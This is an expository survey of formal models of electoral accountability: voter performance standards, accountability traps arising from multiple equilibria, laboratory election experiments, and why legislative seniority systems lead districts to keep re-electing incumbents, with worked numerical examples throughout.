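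To stop undercutting one another, the three voters have to judge the incumbent on something it cannot divide among them, such as total spending. If all three vote to re-elect it only when total spending reaches 9, paying two of them 3 each is no longer enough, and the incumbent has to spend the full 9 to win re-election. Agreeing to raise their demands together would not work, because one of them would still be left out and would start undercutting again.

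Political scientists call voting on national results instead of personal ones "sociotropic". Ferejohn suggests his argument may explain why studies of elections often find sociotropic voting. People might also vote this way because the national economy is better evidence of a government's competence than their own income. Ferejohn's argument does not explain how voters come to agree on a particular standard. He expects them to disagree about which is best, and he expects candidates to make offers that tempt some groups away from the common standard. But he thinks that once voters have agreed on a standard, they will see that these offers are not credible.

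### Why the best standard becomes more lenient

Ferejohn concluded that voters do best to apply the same standard every year. Gieczewski and Li (2023) show that this is wrong in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment with the same title as Ferejohn's article. Ferejohn worked out the best standard for a given year without considering how it affects the incumbent's effort in earlier years. An incumbent that expects an easy standard next year has more to gain from staying in office, so it will work harder now.

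In the illustration without luck, voters can raise this year's standard from 9 to 9.75 by lowering next year's from 9 to 8, but if they also discount next year at 0.75, the gain and the loss are equal. When luck affects results, voters do better with some leniency. Slightly lowering Ferejohn's standard in one year hardly changes the results voters can expect that year, because the incumbent meets the easier standard more often. Voters therefore get extra effort in earlier years and lose almost nothing in return.

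Gieczewski and Li solve a case in which circumstances range from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a defeated incumbent never returns. The table applies their solution to an office worth 100 a year and a discount factor of 0.75, as an illustration:

| | Standard | Worst circumstances in which the incumbent meets it | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 46.7 | 0.500 | 50% |
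| Year 2 | 36.6 | 0.379 | 62% |
| Year 3 | 33.1 | 0.338 | 66% |
| Distant future | 31.3 | 0.318 | 68% |
| Ferejohn's standard, every year | 42.4 | 0.500 | 50% |

The first year's standard can be the highest because there is no earlier year in which it could discourage effort. Over time, voters get about 5% more from the falling standards than from Ferejohn's constant one. A constant standard of around 36 would already give them about 3% more than Ferejohn's, so in this example most of the loss under his standard comes from setting it too high, and the rest from keeping it constant.

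Falling standards require voters to keep to a plan they would later like to change. By year 2, the promise of leniency has already affected year 1, so voters would be better off starting again at 46.7. No single voter gains by breaking the plan, but an electorate that could agree on a new one would want to replace it every year, and politicians who foresaw this would not count on leniency. Gieczewski and Li note that Ferejohn's constant standard is correct if voters can commit to a standard for only one year at a time and behaviour cannot depend on the past. They think Barro's solution needs the same kind of commitment.

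In this model, leniency depends on the date, so a newcomer who takes office in year 10 faces an easy standard from the start. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, in *Political accountability under moral hazard*, let voters consider a politician's whole record. The best incentives then change over each politician's career, and first-term politicians are among the most vulnerable and the hardest-working. According to Gieczewski and Li, voters in that model may eventually give a politician complete job security. The prospect of an easy later career may have made long-serving incumbents work hard at the beginning, so if they now win easily and work less, that doesn't necessarily mean voters have stopped paying attention.

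Ferejohn also found that voters can demand more when office is more valuable, and less when a defeated incumbent is likely to return. In a two-party system, a defeated party only has to wait for the other to fail, so it has less to fear from losing. Gieczewski and Li report that his proofs of these results no longer work after the correction, but the results still hold under additional assumptions.

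### Voters who can act together

In the University of Connecticut working paper *A Median Voter Theorem for Postelection Politics*, Dharmapala and Lehmann (2003) study voters who disagree about policy but all want the incumbent to keep as little money as possible. The incumbent chooses a policy on a line from left to right and an amount of money to keep. Each voter sets the minimum level of satisfaction at which she will vote to re-elect the incumbent.

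A wide range of outcomes can then be Nash equilibria. With five voters, the policy can be anything from the favourite of the second voter from the left to the favourite of the second from the right, and the incumbent can keep any amount from the minimum it will accept up to everything available. Suppose all five voters accept an incumbent that keeps 8 of the 12 in the earlier example. If one voter insists that it keep no more than 3, the incumbent still has four votes and ignores her. If three voters insist together, it has only two votes and has to give way.

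Dharmapala and Lehmann prove that only one outcome is also a strong Nash equilibrium, and so survives group deviations like this one. In that outcome, the incumbent keeps the minimum and adopts the policy favoured by the median voter, who has as many voters to her left as to her right. If the policy were further to the right, the median voter and everyone to her left would form a majority that could gain by acting together. If the incumbent kept more than the minimum, all the voters could gain.

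The result depends on how well voters can organise. Since some of these group deviations might not last, Dharmapala and Lehmann say that a strong Nash equilibrium generally requires binding agreements, although an established convention might be enough. They suggest that political parties could hold such groups together, because parties last long enough to compensate members who give something up. But the model leaves out the possibility that a party leader who can deliver the votes of a majority might also make a private deal with the incumbent.

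If voters can talk but cannot bind themselves, the milder test of coalition-proofness is more appropriate. It rules out any outcome that every voter likes less than the median policy with the minimum kept, but it leaves some other policies possible. To eliminate these, Dharmapala and Lehmann assume that voters are "ideologically loyal": those on the left never re-elect an incumbent whose policy is to the right of the median, and those on the right never re-elect one whose policy is to the left. The median policy with the minimum kept is then the only coalition-proof outcome. This loyalty does not make voters worse off when all candidates are the same, but Dharmapala and Lehmann acknowledge that it might require people to vote against their own interests in other settings.

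### Candidates who differ

The political scientist James Fearon raised a more general version of this problem in 1999. Voters follow a standard only because they don't care who wins. Suppose, in the example with a budget of 12, that the challenger would run the country slightly better, by an amount worth 0.1 a year to voters. They would then prefer the challenger even if the incumbent had spent 9 on public services. The incumbent foresees this and keeps everything. If the incumbent is slightly better instead, voters will re-elect it even after it has kept everything, so it has no reason to spend. In either case, voters can lose 9 a year in public services because of a difference of 0.1 between the candidates.

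One reply is that voters might enforce the standard to protect their reputation. If politicians expected a single lapse to make voters lenient forever, voters would enforce the standard, because a lapse would gain them 0.1 a year and lose them 9 a year. But this requires politicians to respond to voters' past behaviour, which the models above do not allow. Voters might also persuade one another to overlook a lapse and start again, like members of an ethnic group deciding whether to forgive a greedy leader. And in a large electorate, each person's vote has almost no effect on the collective reputation, so she may as well vote for the better candidate.

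*Lexicographic Voting* (Klingelhöfer 2015) offers a different reply for candidates who differ in policy. Two parties can commit to a policy before the election, but not to how much money they will keep. Voters choose the party whose policy they prefer, and consider how much the incumbent kept only if they like both policies equally. Competition then leads both parties to adopt the median voter's favourite policy. She is indifferent between them, so she can reward or punish the incumbent for its record without giving up a policy she prefers. In the example, voters must let the incumbent keep at least (1 − 0.75) × 12 = 3, the same as when policy played no part.

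A performance standard works less well if the parties don't know exactly what the median voter wants. The parties then often choose different policies, and the incumbent sometimes loses even if it has kept no more than voters allow. Suppose an incumbent that meets the standard wins only 80% of the time, while one that keeps everything always loses. Voters then have to let it keep at least 4.8 instead of 3, so the highest standard they can enforce falls from 9 to 7.2.

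Klingelhöfer's reply also depends on parties being able to choose the same policy, but a less able candidate cannot choose to be as able as a rival. Klingelhöfer mentions a model by Schwabe in which politicians differ in quality, but the standard changes over time so that voters are indifferent between them. This important result requires a carefully adjusted standard, and it is not obvious how real voters would find it. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) show in *Accountability and Information in Elections* that using elections to learn about an incumbent's ability also creates incentives that may conflict with choosing the best politician.

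Voters may also enjoy rewarding fair behaviour and punishing unfair behaviour. Blumenthal and Nunnari (2026), in *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability*, study voters who feel this way and also want competent politicians. Such voters would remove a greedy incumbent if the satisfaction of punishing it were worth more to them than the 0.1 they would gain by keeping it. Small differences between candidates would then no longer destroy the standard, but large ones still could.

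### Laboratory elections

Dasgupta (1997), in *Three Essays on the Electoral Mechanism*, tested a model similar to Ferejohn's on undergraduates. Five were voters, and two others played the incumbent and the challenger. In each period, the incumbent chose an effort level from 0 to 95. More effort cost the incumbent more but raised the chance that voters would receive a high payment rather than a low one. Voters saw only the payment, then decided by majority whether to keep the incumbent. From the 25th period on, each trial had a one in ten chance of ending after every period, so nobody knew which election would be the last.

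The model has a continuous range of equilibria, from no effort to a fairly high level, so theory alone could not predict how hard the incumbents would work. It did predict that, if voters' behaviour stayed the same, they would work harder when office paid more and when effort made more difference. Both predictions proved correct:

| Value of office (francs, the laboratory currency) | Increase in the chance of a high payment per unit of effort | Average effort |
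|---|---|---|
| 7,425 | 1 percentage point | 67.4 |
| 7,425 | 0.6 percentage points | 44.4 |
| 5,000 | 1 percentage point | 48.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 percentage points | 32.3 |

In two other treatments, effort had no effect on payments, and incumbents chose average effort levels of only 5.2 and 2.5. Incumbents also made little effort in separate sessions where they served for a single period with no election afterwards.

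Voters responded to results. In the treatment with the highest effort, they re-elected every incumbent who produced a high payment but only 8% of those who produced a low one. Dasgupta tried to predict individual votes by assuming that voters keep the incumbent if this period's payment is above the average so far. This rule predicted about 82% of votes correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of its errors were votes to re-elect an incumbent after a low payment.

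These results do not prove that voters were enforcing a standard for its own sake. The students who played candidates differed considerably in how hard they worked, so voters also had a reason to look for the more diligent one. Dasgupta tested this with a second rule, in which voters compare the average payments they received under each candidate. It predicted 78% of votes, too close to the first rule's 82% to show which rule voters were using. The experiment also made it easy to agree on a standard, because there were only two possible payments. A design with many possible payments would show whether voters can settle on one threshold.

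*Selection vs. accountability* (Feltovich and Giovannoni, 2015) reports an experiment in which an official took money from a common fund, everyone learned how much, and voters then chose between the official and a randomly selected challenger. Officials took less when the future mattered more, as in the illustration. They also took less when candidates could make non-binding promises. Voters rewarded candidates who promised to take less and punished those who broke their promises. A promise may have helped to set the standard by which voters later judged the official, whereas Barro and Ferejohn assume that voters ignore promises.

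In *Social Identity and Electoral Accountability*, Duell and Landa let voters consider both a representative's observable effort and her likely competence. When the experimenters gave participants group identities, voters put more weight on effort, but representatives who shared an identity with their voters tended to exert less effort.

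## When the voter's expectation of effort shapes the effort

Voters who follow a performance standard only because they are indifferent between the candidates will abandon it as soon as one candidate is slightly better. Ashworth and colleagues study a voter who wants only to elect the better candidate. She has a reason to keep to a standard, because good results suggest an able incumbent. The model can have several equilibria even with a single voter. The incumbent responds to the voter's expectations, unlike ministers who work hard only if they themselves expect their government to last.

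The incumbent has either high or low ability, and neither he nor the voter knows which. He chooses how hard to work in his first term. Results depend on his effort, his ability and luck. The voter sees only the results, then keeps him or replaces him with a challenger. Because no election follows the second term, whoever wins will make the least possible effort, so the voter cares only about ability. She re-elects the incumbent if his results make him more likely than the challenger to have high ability.

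### Two expectations that both come true

In this illustration, half of all politicians have high ability, and average results are as follows:

| | Low ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0 | 1 |
| High effort | 0.5 | 3 |

Luck adds a random amount with a standard normal distribution, so it changes the result by less than 1 about two-thirds of the time.

The voter's standard lies halfway between the results she expects from the two types. If she expects low effort, the standard is 0.5. If she expects high effort, it is 1.75, because she attributes part of any success to hard work. The incumbent's chances of re-election are therefore:

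| | Voter expects low effort | Voter expects high effort |
|---|---|---|
| High ability, low effort | 69% | 23% |
| High ability, high effort | 99% | 89% |
| Low ability, low effort | 31% | 4% |
| Low ability, high effort | 50% | 11% |
| **Average, low effort** | 50% | 13% |
| **Average, high effort** | 75% | 50% |

The incumbent does not know his ability, so he considers his chance of re-election averaged over the abilities he might have. Suppose a second term is worth 10 to him and high effort reduces his utility by 3. If the voter expects low effort, working hard raises his chance of re-election by about 0.25, which is worth only 2.5, so he chooses low effort. If she expects high effort, choosing low effort lowers his chance by about 0.37, a loss of 3.7, so he works hard. In both cases he does what she expected. The same happens whenever high effort reduces his utility by between about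 2.5 and 3.7.

The voter does better in the high-effort equilibrium. The average first-term result is 1.75 instead of 0.5, and the second-term politician has high ability 70% of the time instead of 60%. But the voter cannot bring about this equilibrium simply by raising her standard. Suppose the incumbent made low effort, as she expected, and the result is 1. He then has a 62% chance of having high ability, compared with 50% for the challenger. If she held to a standard of 1.75, she would have to dismiss the candidate she thinks is better.

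### The condition for several equilibria

Effort and ability are complements if ability makes more difference to results when effort is high, and substitutes if it makes less. They are complements in the illustration, where ability adds 1 to a politician's results if he makes little effort and 2.5 if he works hard. Ashworth and colleagues give an example in which ability means being on good terms with the civil service. Time spent designing a reform achieves more if the politician has good relations with officials, because they will carry it out, so effort and ability are complements. If he instead spends the time monitoring officials, it achieves more when relations are bad, so effort and ability are substitutes.

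Two levels of effort can both be equilibria of the same game only if moving from the lower to the higher raises the chance of re-election at least as much when the voter expects the higher level as when she expects the lower. In the illustration, the increase is 0.37 when she expects the higher level and 0.25 when she expects the lower. Ashworth and colleagues prove that whenever this condition holds, some value of office and some costs of effort make both levels equilibria. The condition does not guarantee more than one equilibrium for every value and cost.

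The table of re-election chances also shows why the condition depends on how common able politicians are. When the standard rises from 0.5 to 1.75, the gain in re-election chances from effort rises from 30 to 67 percentage points for an able incumbent, who can meet the higher standard only by working. The gain falls from 19 to 7 points for a less able incumbent, who will probably miss the standard anyway. High expectations therefore encourage effort only if the incumbent is reasonably likely to be able. Here the condition holds if at least 26% of politicians have high ability.

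More generally, if the incumbent and challenger are equally likely to be able, the required share is below half when effort and ability are complements, exactly half when they add together, and above half when they are substitutes. Complementarity therefore makes several equilibria easier to obtain, but they can also arise without it.

This differs from an older result about employees. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, study people who work hard because their future pay depends on how talented employers think they are. In their standard example, performance is the sum of talent, effort and normally distributed luck. An extra unit of performance raises the employers' estimate of talent by the same amount whatever effort they expected. The reward for effort therefore does not depend on expectations, so there is only one equilibrium. They credit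 their companion article, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, with the finding that complementarity between talent and effort can produce several equilibria.

Re-election is all or nothing, unlike a wage that rises steadily with estimated talent, so the value of an extra unit of performance depends on how close the incumbent is to the standard for re-election. Ashworth and colleagues give an example in which effort and ability add together and 75% of politicians are able. An extra unit of effort raises the chance of re-election by 0.28 if the voter doesn't expect it and by 0.35 if she does. If a second term is worth 10 and the effort has a cost of 3, the incumbent makes the effort only if the voter expects it, so there are two equilibria. If the cost falls to 2, the incumbent makes the effort whatever she expects, and only one equilibrium remains.

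### Why more effort can leave the voter worse off

The voter learns more about ability from results when able and less able incumbents produce very different results. When effort and ability are complements, hard work widens this gap, so the voter gets better results now and a better choice of politician later. When they are substitutes, hard work narrows the gap, and the voter makes more mistakes at the election because a less able incumbent who works hard looks much like an able one.

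Ashworth and colleagues construct a case in which these mistakes outweigh the benefit of the extra effort. Some 60% of politicians are able, and average results are:

| Effort | Low ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 39 |
| Moderate | 35 | 37 |
| Minimum | 0 | 36 |

With a second term worth 10 and costs of 5, 0.5 and 0, high and moderate effort are both equilibria. High effort raises average first-term results from 36.2 to 38.6, but it narrows the gap between the two types from 2 to 1, so the chance of an able politician in the second term falls from 76% to 69%. Ability is worth 36 in the second term because nobody works hard then, so average second-term results fall from 27.5 to 24.9. Over both terms, the voter gets 63.7 with moderate effort and 63.5 with high effort.

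The difference is small even though the example makes ability overwhelmingly important in the second term and only slightly important in the first. The example therefore proves that more effort can harm the voter, but does not suggest that this is common. Ashworth and colleagues also find that more effort is always better for the voter if nearly all politicians are able or nearly all are not, because she then has little to gain from choosing between them.

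The conflict takes another form when politicians know their own type, as in Duggan and Martinelli (2019), *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy*. Voters observe only noisy outcomes of politicians' policies, and better types prefer higher policies. Some below-average politicians choose between "taking it easy", with policies close to their own favourites, and "going for broke" by imitating better types. As office becomes very valuable, the voters' standard rises without limit. Under some further assumptions, even the worst type almost always imitates the best and wins re-election. Elections then make politicians work but do little to sort good ones from bad. Policies may also be higher than voters want. For example, a government might overstimulate the economy to convince voters that it is good at managing it.

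### Accountability traps

Ashworth and colleagues say that a society is in an accountability trap if the same model has another equilibrium that is better for voters. Two countries could have identical constitutions, equally able politicians and voters who want the same things, yet differ in how hard their politicians work. Cynical voters expect little effort, so they see modest results as evidence of ability, and politicians have no reason to do more. A country could also be trapped in an equilibrium with too much effort, because extra effort can make it harder for voters to select able politicians.

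Institutional reform may not move a country out of a low-effort equilibrium. In the first illustration, both equilibria exist whenever a second term is worth between about 8.2 and 12.2. Raising its value from 10 to 11, perhaps through a higher salary, leaves both in place. Raising it to 13 makes low effort unsustainable, because even if the voter expects low effort, the incumbent would gain 3.2 from high effort and lose 3 by exerting it.

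A larger reward for holding office can also lead to less effort. Ashworth and colleagues give an example with three levels of effort in which none and moderate effort are both equilibria when office is worth 1. When office is worth 1.26, moderate effort is no longer an equilibrium, because an incumbent whom the voter expects to make a moderate effort would gain by making the greatest effort instead. The greatest effort isn't an equilibrium either, because a voter who expected it would set a higher standard, and the effort would no longer be worthwhile. Only the equilibrium with no effort remains. The numbers have to be finely balanced for this to happen, but a reformer can't assume that paying politicians more will improve the best available equilibrium.

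### Norms about when to replace an incumbent

We cannot learn from a two-period model whether a trap would last. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) study politicians who can stay in office indefinitely. Some are good types who always work, and the rest are opportunists who work only to keep their jobs. Each voter cares only about effort in the current period and can replace the incumbent with a newcomer of unknown type.

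Whether there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work depends on how strong their incentives are. Suppose voters see only success or failure, and the result matches the incumbent's effort with probability p. Let κ be the cost of effort as a share of what a period in office is worth, and δ the value politicians put on the next period relative to this one. Such an equilibrium exists, as long as replacing an incumbent costs voters little, if

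δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)).

If the burden of effort is half the value of office and results correctly reflect effort 80% of the time, δ must be at least 0.71. If they do so only 60% of the time, no amount of patience is enough.

When the condition holds, there are also bad equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. In one of them, voters dismiss any incumbent whose success is followed by a failure, so every incumbent eventually loses office, including the good ones. Voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent with a better reputation than the average newcomer, because they expect an opportunist with that record to relax while a new one would still try. Political norms about replacement therefore determine the outcome, even in the long run.

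When the condition fails, incentives are weak, and opportunists shirk so often that they cannot hide what they are. Voters expect little from newcomers, so they re-elect any incumbent with a strong enough reputation. In every equilibrium they eventually find a good politician and keep him forever, although the theorem does not establish how long this takes. When incentives are strong, a good long-run outcome is possible but not guaranteed.

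The guarantee when incentives are weak is more secure than the construction of the bad equilibria. The construction uses a loose restriction on what voters believe about an incumbent who has survived when he was certain to be dismissed, which the guarantee does not need.

### Voters who reward fairness

"Expecting more" of a politician can mean predicting more effort or believing that he owes it. Blumenthal and Nunnari separate the two. Their voter predicts effort correctly, but rewards or punishes it against a separate level that she considers fair. She re-elects the incumbent if

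estimated ability + η(a − f)B ≥ average ability.

Here a is the incumbent's effort (or the voter's prediction of it, if she cannot see it), f is the fair level, B is the value of office and η is how strongly she wants to reward or punish him.

Effort and ability add together in this model, and there is only one equilibrium if office is not too valuable. Countries with identical institutions can still differ, because they may have different ideas of fairness. A more demanding norm of fairness encourages effort if politicians already exceed it. If they fall short, it discourages them, because re-election becomes so unlikely that a little extra work hardly improves their chances. Voters who respond to lazy politicians by demanding more may therefore make them work even less.

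Fairness also changes the effect of letting the voter see effort directly. In the first illustration, making effort visible would eliminate the good equilibrium. The voter would adjust her standard to the effort she saw, so the incumbent would win half the time either way and have no reason to work. In Blumenthal and Nunnari's model, an extra unit of hidden effort raises the voter's estimate of ability by λ, the share of the variation in results that comes from ability rather than luck. An extra unit of visible effort does not affect that estimate but earns the incumbent credit of ηB for fairness. Making effort visible therefore increases it if ηB is greater than λ. If λ is 0.5 and office is worth 10, η must be greater than 0.05.

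### Challengers who may not run

In the models so far, the voter has always had an alternative to the incumbent. Morrier (2025), in *Challenger entry and electoral accountability*, lets the challenger stay out if his chance of winning is too small to justify the cost of a campaign. The incumbent knows her own ability, and if she is able, she also knows which of two policies is right. A less able incumbent knows only which is more likely to be right, but may choose the bolder policy to look well informed. Voters sometimes learn the incumbent's ability before the election.

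Suppose the safe policy is right 60% of the time and the incumbent values the second term at 90% of the first. By Morrier's formula, the bold policy is worth choosing for a less able incumbent only if it raises her chance of re-election by at least 37 percentage points. If voters have a 70% chance of discovering her ability and the challenger always runs, the bold policy can raise her chance by at most 30 points, so she chooses the safe one. But if looking able might keep the challenger from running, the bold policy can raise her chance by up to 100 points and may be worth choosing.

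Higher campaign costs can also improve policy. They make challengers more reluctant to run, so an incumbent who looks good enough to deter them without posturing can choose the policy she thinks is best. But voters then lose the chance to replace her if they discover that she is not able, so they benefit overall only under fairly narrow conditions. Morrier contrasts this with a model by Braz Camargo and Arianna Degan in which the incumbent chooses effort, as in Ashworth and colleagues. In that model, barriers to challengers raise the incumbent's chances of re-election after both success and failure. She works harder if her chances rise more after success, and less hard if they rise more after failure.

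Morrier's model can have several equilibria when the challenger is moderately motivated. These equilibria differ in how often the challenger runs and how often voters keep the incumbent, but not in policy. Different voting behaviour in two similar countries is therefore not enough to show that one is in an accountability trap.

### How to recognise a trap

Ashworth and colleagues support the idea of traps by observing that countries with similar democratic institutions are governed very differently, and that voters in badly governed ones often do not punish poor results. They also cite the political scientist Miriam Golden, who notes that improvements often come suddenly, "as part of a wave of public revulsion". Unmeasured differences in institutions or in what voters care about could also explain these patterns.

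A stricter standard from voters does not necessarily mean more effort from the incumbent. In one of Ashworth and colleagues' examples, the incumbent has only a 10% chance of being able and the challenger has an 80% chance, so the incumbent needs outstanding results to be re-elected. Because effort and ability are complements, results are more informative about his ability when he works hard. He then needs a result of only 4.8, compared with 5.1 when he does not work hard. With suitable costs of effort, high effort with the 4.8 standard and low effort with the 5.1 standard are both equilibria of the same game.

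A more informative survey could test what voters infer from results by describing the same record to voters in two countries and asking how competent the politician seems. In the first illustration, a result of 1 implies a 62% chance that the incumbent is able if voters expect low effort, but only 13% if they expect high effort. If voters in the badly governed country are just more tolerant, they should judge him as incompetent as voters in the other country do, but re-elect him anyway. If they are in a trap, they should think he is good at his job. The survey should ask separately how hard politicians work and how hard they ought to work, because Blumenthal and Nunnari's explanation depends on the second answer.

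A temporary reform could help to distinguish a trap from an institutional problem. Suppose the value of a second term rises from 10 to 13 for several elections and then returns to 10. In the illustration, if voters come to expect hard work in the meantime, incumbents should keep working hard after the reform ends. If there is only one equilibrium at each value of office, effort should fall back. In real politics, the reform might also attract better candidates who then stay, which would look like a lasting change in expectations. A laboratory experiment could avoid this problem by assigning abilities at random and temporarily raising the value of office for some groups.

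## Districts that re-elect their legislators to keep seniority

Voters in a legislative district may have a reason to keep their incumbent even when a challenger is abler. Many legislatures give long-serving members more say over how to divide public money, and a newcomer starts with the least seniority, so a district can lose by electing a challenger who is just as good as its present member. McKelvey and Riezman (1992) use this in *Seniority in Legislatures* to explain that legislators adopt seniority because it helps them keep their seats.

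### The three stages of a session

The same kind of session repeats forever in the model. As the working-paper version, *Seniority in Legislatures* (1990), sets it out, each session has three stages:

1. The legislators decide by majority vote whether to adopt a seniority system. A member counts as senior if her voters have re-elected her at least once.
2. They divide a fixed budget among their districts. A random draw, which favours senior members if there is a seniority system, picks one member to propose a division. If a majority accepts it, the bargaining ends. Otherwise another draw picks a new proposer.
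3. Voters in each district keep their member or replace her with a newcomer. Their decisions determine who is senior in the next session.

The second stage follows a standard bargaining model by David Baron and John Ferejohn. The value of seniority depends on this stage, so we can start there and work backwards.

### An example with three districts

In an illustrative example, three districts share a budget of 12. Under the seniority system, only senior members can make the first proposal, and each is equally likely to do so. If the first proposal fails, all three members have an equal chance of making the next one.

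After a failed proposal, each district can therefore expect 12/3 = 4, so a member accepts any offer of at least 4. The proposer needs only one vote besides her own. She offers 4 to one colleague and nothing to the other, and keeps 8 for her district. Each colleague has an even chance of receiving the 4, so each can expect 2 on average.

Suppose A and B have senior members and C has a junior one. A senior member makes the first proposal half the time, so her district expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. The junior member's district expects 2. Without the seniority system, each district would expect 4, so the two senior members vote for the system and it passes.

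| Senior members | Does the system pass? | Senior district gets | Junior district gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | It makes no difference | 4 | – |
| 2 | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | No, the two juniors reject it | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | It makes no difference | – | 4 |

If all three districts re-elect their members, everyone is senior in the next session and each district gets 4. If A alone elects a newcomer, it gets 2 while B and C get 5 each. The loss lasts one session, because the newcomer becomes senior after one re-election, but A gains nothing in return. C, whose current member is junior, gets 4 next session if it re-elects that member and 2 if it elects another newcomer. No district gains by replacing its member alone, so voters always re-elect incumbents.

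When every district re-elects its legislator and all members are senior, each district receives what it would have received without a seniority system. The system's only effect is then to penalise a district that elects a newcomer. Without seniority, a district would get 4 whoever represented it, so its voters could dismiss a legislator who fell short of their performance standard and lose nothing. Seniority makes every incumbent worth 2 more to her district than an otherwise identical challenger, which weakens any threat to dismiss her.

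McKelvey and Riezman prove that an equilibrium with a seniority system and guaranteed re-election exists, but not that it is the only one. In the example, there is another equilibrium in which all three districts replace their members after every session. If one district kept its member instead, she would be the only senior legislator, her two colleagues would reject the seniority system, and her district would still get 4, so no district gains by deviating.

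### Why seniority should count only for the first proposal

In the example, seniority stops mattering once a proposal has failed. In *Initial Versus Continuing Proposal Power in Legislative Seniority* (1993), McKelvey and Riezman compare this with a system in which senior members keep their advantage in later rounds. They find no equilibrium in which legislators choose this second system and voters re-elect incumbents. Keeping the advantage makes senior members less attractive as coalition partners.

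A milder version of the example shows why. Suppose each of the two senior members has a 40% chance of proposing and the junior member has 20%. If these chances apply only to the first proposal, a senior district expects 4.4 and the junior district 3.2. If they apply in every round, a senior member expects more if a proposal fails, so she demands more for her vote, and proposers choose the junior member more often. If legislators are patient, this continues until a senior proposer picks the junior member as her partner three times out of four. Every district then expects 4. The senior members propose more often but join fewer coalitions, and these effects cancel, so voters have no reason to keep them.

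The argument depends on proposers choosing the partner who will accept the smallest share, and people in experiments often do not. Lee and Sethi (2023), in *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining*, put 198 participants into groups of three with at most two rounds of bargaining. In the basic version, the members' chances of proposing were 36%, 33% and 31%. By Lee and Sethi's formulas, they should have received 25%, 33% and 42% of the budget. But in three of the four versions, members with a higher chance of proposing earned more, because proposers often preferred the partner who was more likely to propose. This did not happen in the version where a computer carried out the second round. Seniority might therefore keep some of its value in practice even if it counted in every round.

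### Letting legislators write the rule

In McKelvey and Riezman's model, legislators can only accept or reject a seniority system with a fixed definition of "senior". *Seniority and Incumbency in Legislatures* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2014) simplifies and generalises the model, and lets legislators also choose how many terms make a member senior. According to *Voter Behavior, Term Limits and Seniority Advantage in Pork Barrel Politics* (Rodet, 2013), the cutoff in equilibrium is the median length of service, which makes a bare majority senior. Muthoo and Shepsle argue that the main reason for adopting seniority may be its effect on elections, whereas political scientists have often explained it by its usefulness to the legislature, such as putting experienced people in charge.

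Eguia and Shepsle (2012), in *Endogenous agendas and seniority advantage*, rank every member individually and let one of them write the rule. A random draw picks the author, who proposes how likely each member should be to make the first proposal on the budget. If a majority rejects the rule, all N members have equal chances and each district expects 1/N of the budget. A member's district also expects exactly 1/N if the new rule gives her a 1/N chance of proposing, so that is the price of her vote. The author pays it to just enough colleagues for a majority and keeps the remaining probability. In a legislature of 15, the results are:

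| | Chance of making the first proposal | Expected share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the rule | 53% | 30% |
| Each of seven senior colleagues | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Each of seven junior colleagues | 0% | 3.3% |

Ranking members individually by seniority makes the inequality last as long as the senior members stay. In Eguia and Shepsle's version with three districts, one of the two most senior members always writes the rule, and the expected shares of a budget of 12 are again 5, 5 and 2. A senior district that replaces its member gets 2 instead of 5 in every later session. The junior district gets 2 whether or not it re-elects its member, so its voters are indifferent until a more senior member dies or retires.

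The author doesn't need to choose senior colleagues, since any seven votes would do. Eguia and Shepsle defend the seniority equilibrium on the grounds that it gives incumbents the largest advantage over newcomers. That protects members who face an attractive challenger, and may also let senior members keep more money for themselves. Incumbents could plausibly want this, but it is less clear that a single author, who serves her own district equally well with any majority, would choose the rule that is best for incumbents as a group.

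Voters can also behave in ways that McKelvey and Riezman's model excludes. Suppose the junior district's voters will dismiss their member unless the rule gives her exactly a one-in-six chance of proposing. She will now accept less in return for her vote, because with equal chances she would lose her seat. The rule's author therefore seeks her vote instead of the other senior member's, and the expected shares become 4.5, 4.5 and 3. The junior district gains by asking for less, much as voters who want separate payments undercut one another. Eguia and Shepsle consider this equilibrium implausible, because voters would have to commit themselves to a peculiar rule and explain it to their member. They also show that always re-electing the incumbent remains a best response even when voters can use such strategies.

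Their results also show that seniority can survive in every round, not just in the first proposal, if the legislature is free to choose an extreme enough rule. If the author can set the chances for every round, she can shut junior members out completely. They then gain nothing by rejecting an offer, so they have no bargaining power. In the 15-member example, the author's expected share rises from 30% to 53% and the junior members' falls to zero.

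In all these equilibria, legislators ignore earlier sessions except for their effect on seniority. A repeated bargaining experiment by Agranov and co-authors (2016) casts doubt on this assumption. Coalitions and agenda-setters persisted from one round of bargaining to the next, contrary to the theory. A model in which players remember only who most recently deviated is enough to explain the pattern. Long-serving legislators might hold on to power through durable coalitions, without a formal seniority rule.

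### Are the districts in a prisoner's dilemma?

In the example so far, newcomers are no better than incumbents, so permanent re-election does not harm voters. Suppose instead that all three incumbents oppose their voters on some issue, and that replacing one with a like-minded newcomer is worth 1.5 to her district. If all three districts replaced their incumbents, each would get 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 instead of 4. Rodet calls their predicament the "seniority trap" and describes it as a prisoner's dilemma. For it to be one, re-electing the incumbent would have to be the better choice for each district whatever the others did.

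Whether that is true depends on what happens to seniority when most members are new. The next table extends the original example. It gives the amount of money a district loses in the next session by replacing its member:

| Other districts that re-elect | If a majority can reject the system | If the system is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

When a majority can reject the seniority system, seniority is worth less as more districts elect newcomers. A district that expects both others to re-elect would lose 2 and gain 1.5 by electing a newcomer, so it re-elects too. If it expects both others to elect newcomers, it loses nothing by doing the same. The districts therefore face a coordination problem with two equilibria, one in which all re-elect and one in which all elect newcomers. When the system is permanent, a lone senior member would always make the first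 proposal and get 8 for the district instead of 4. Each district then does better by re-electing whatever the others do, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

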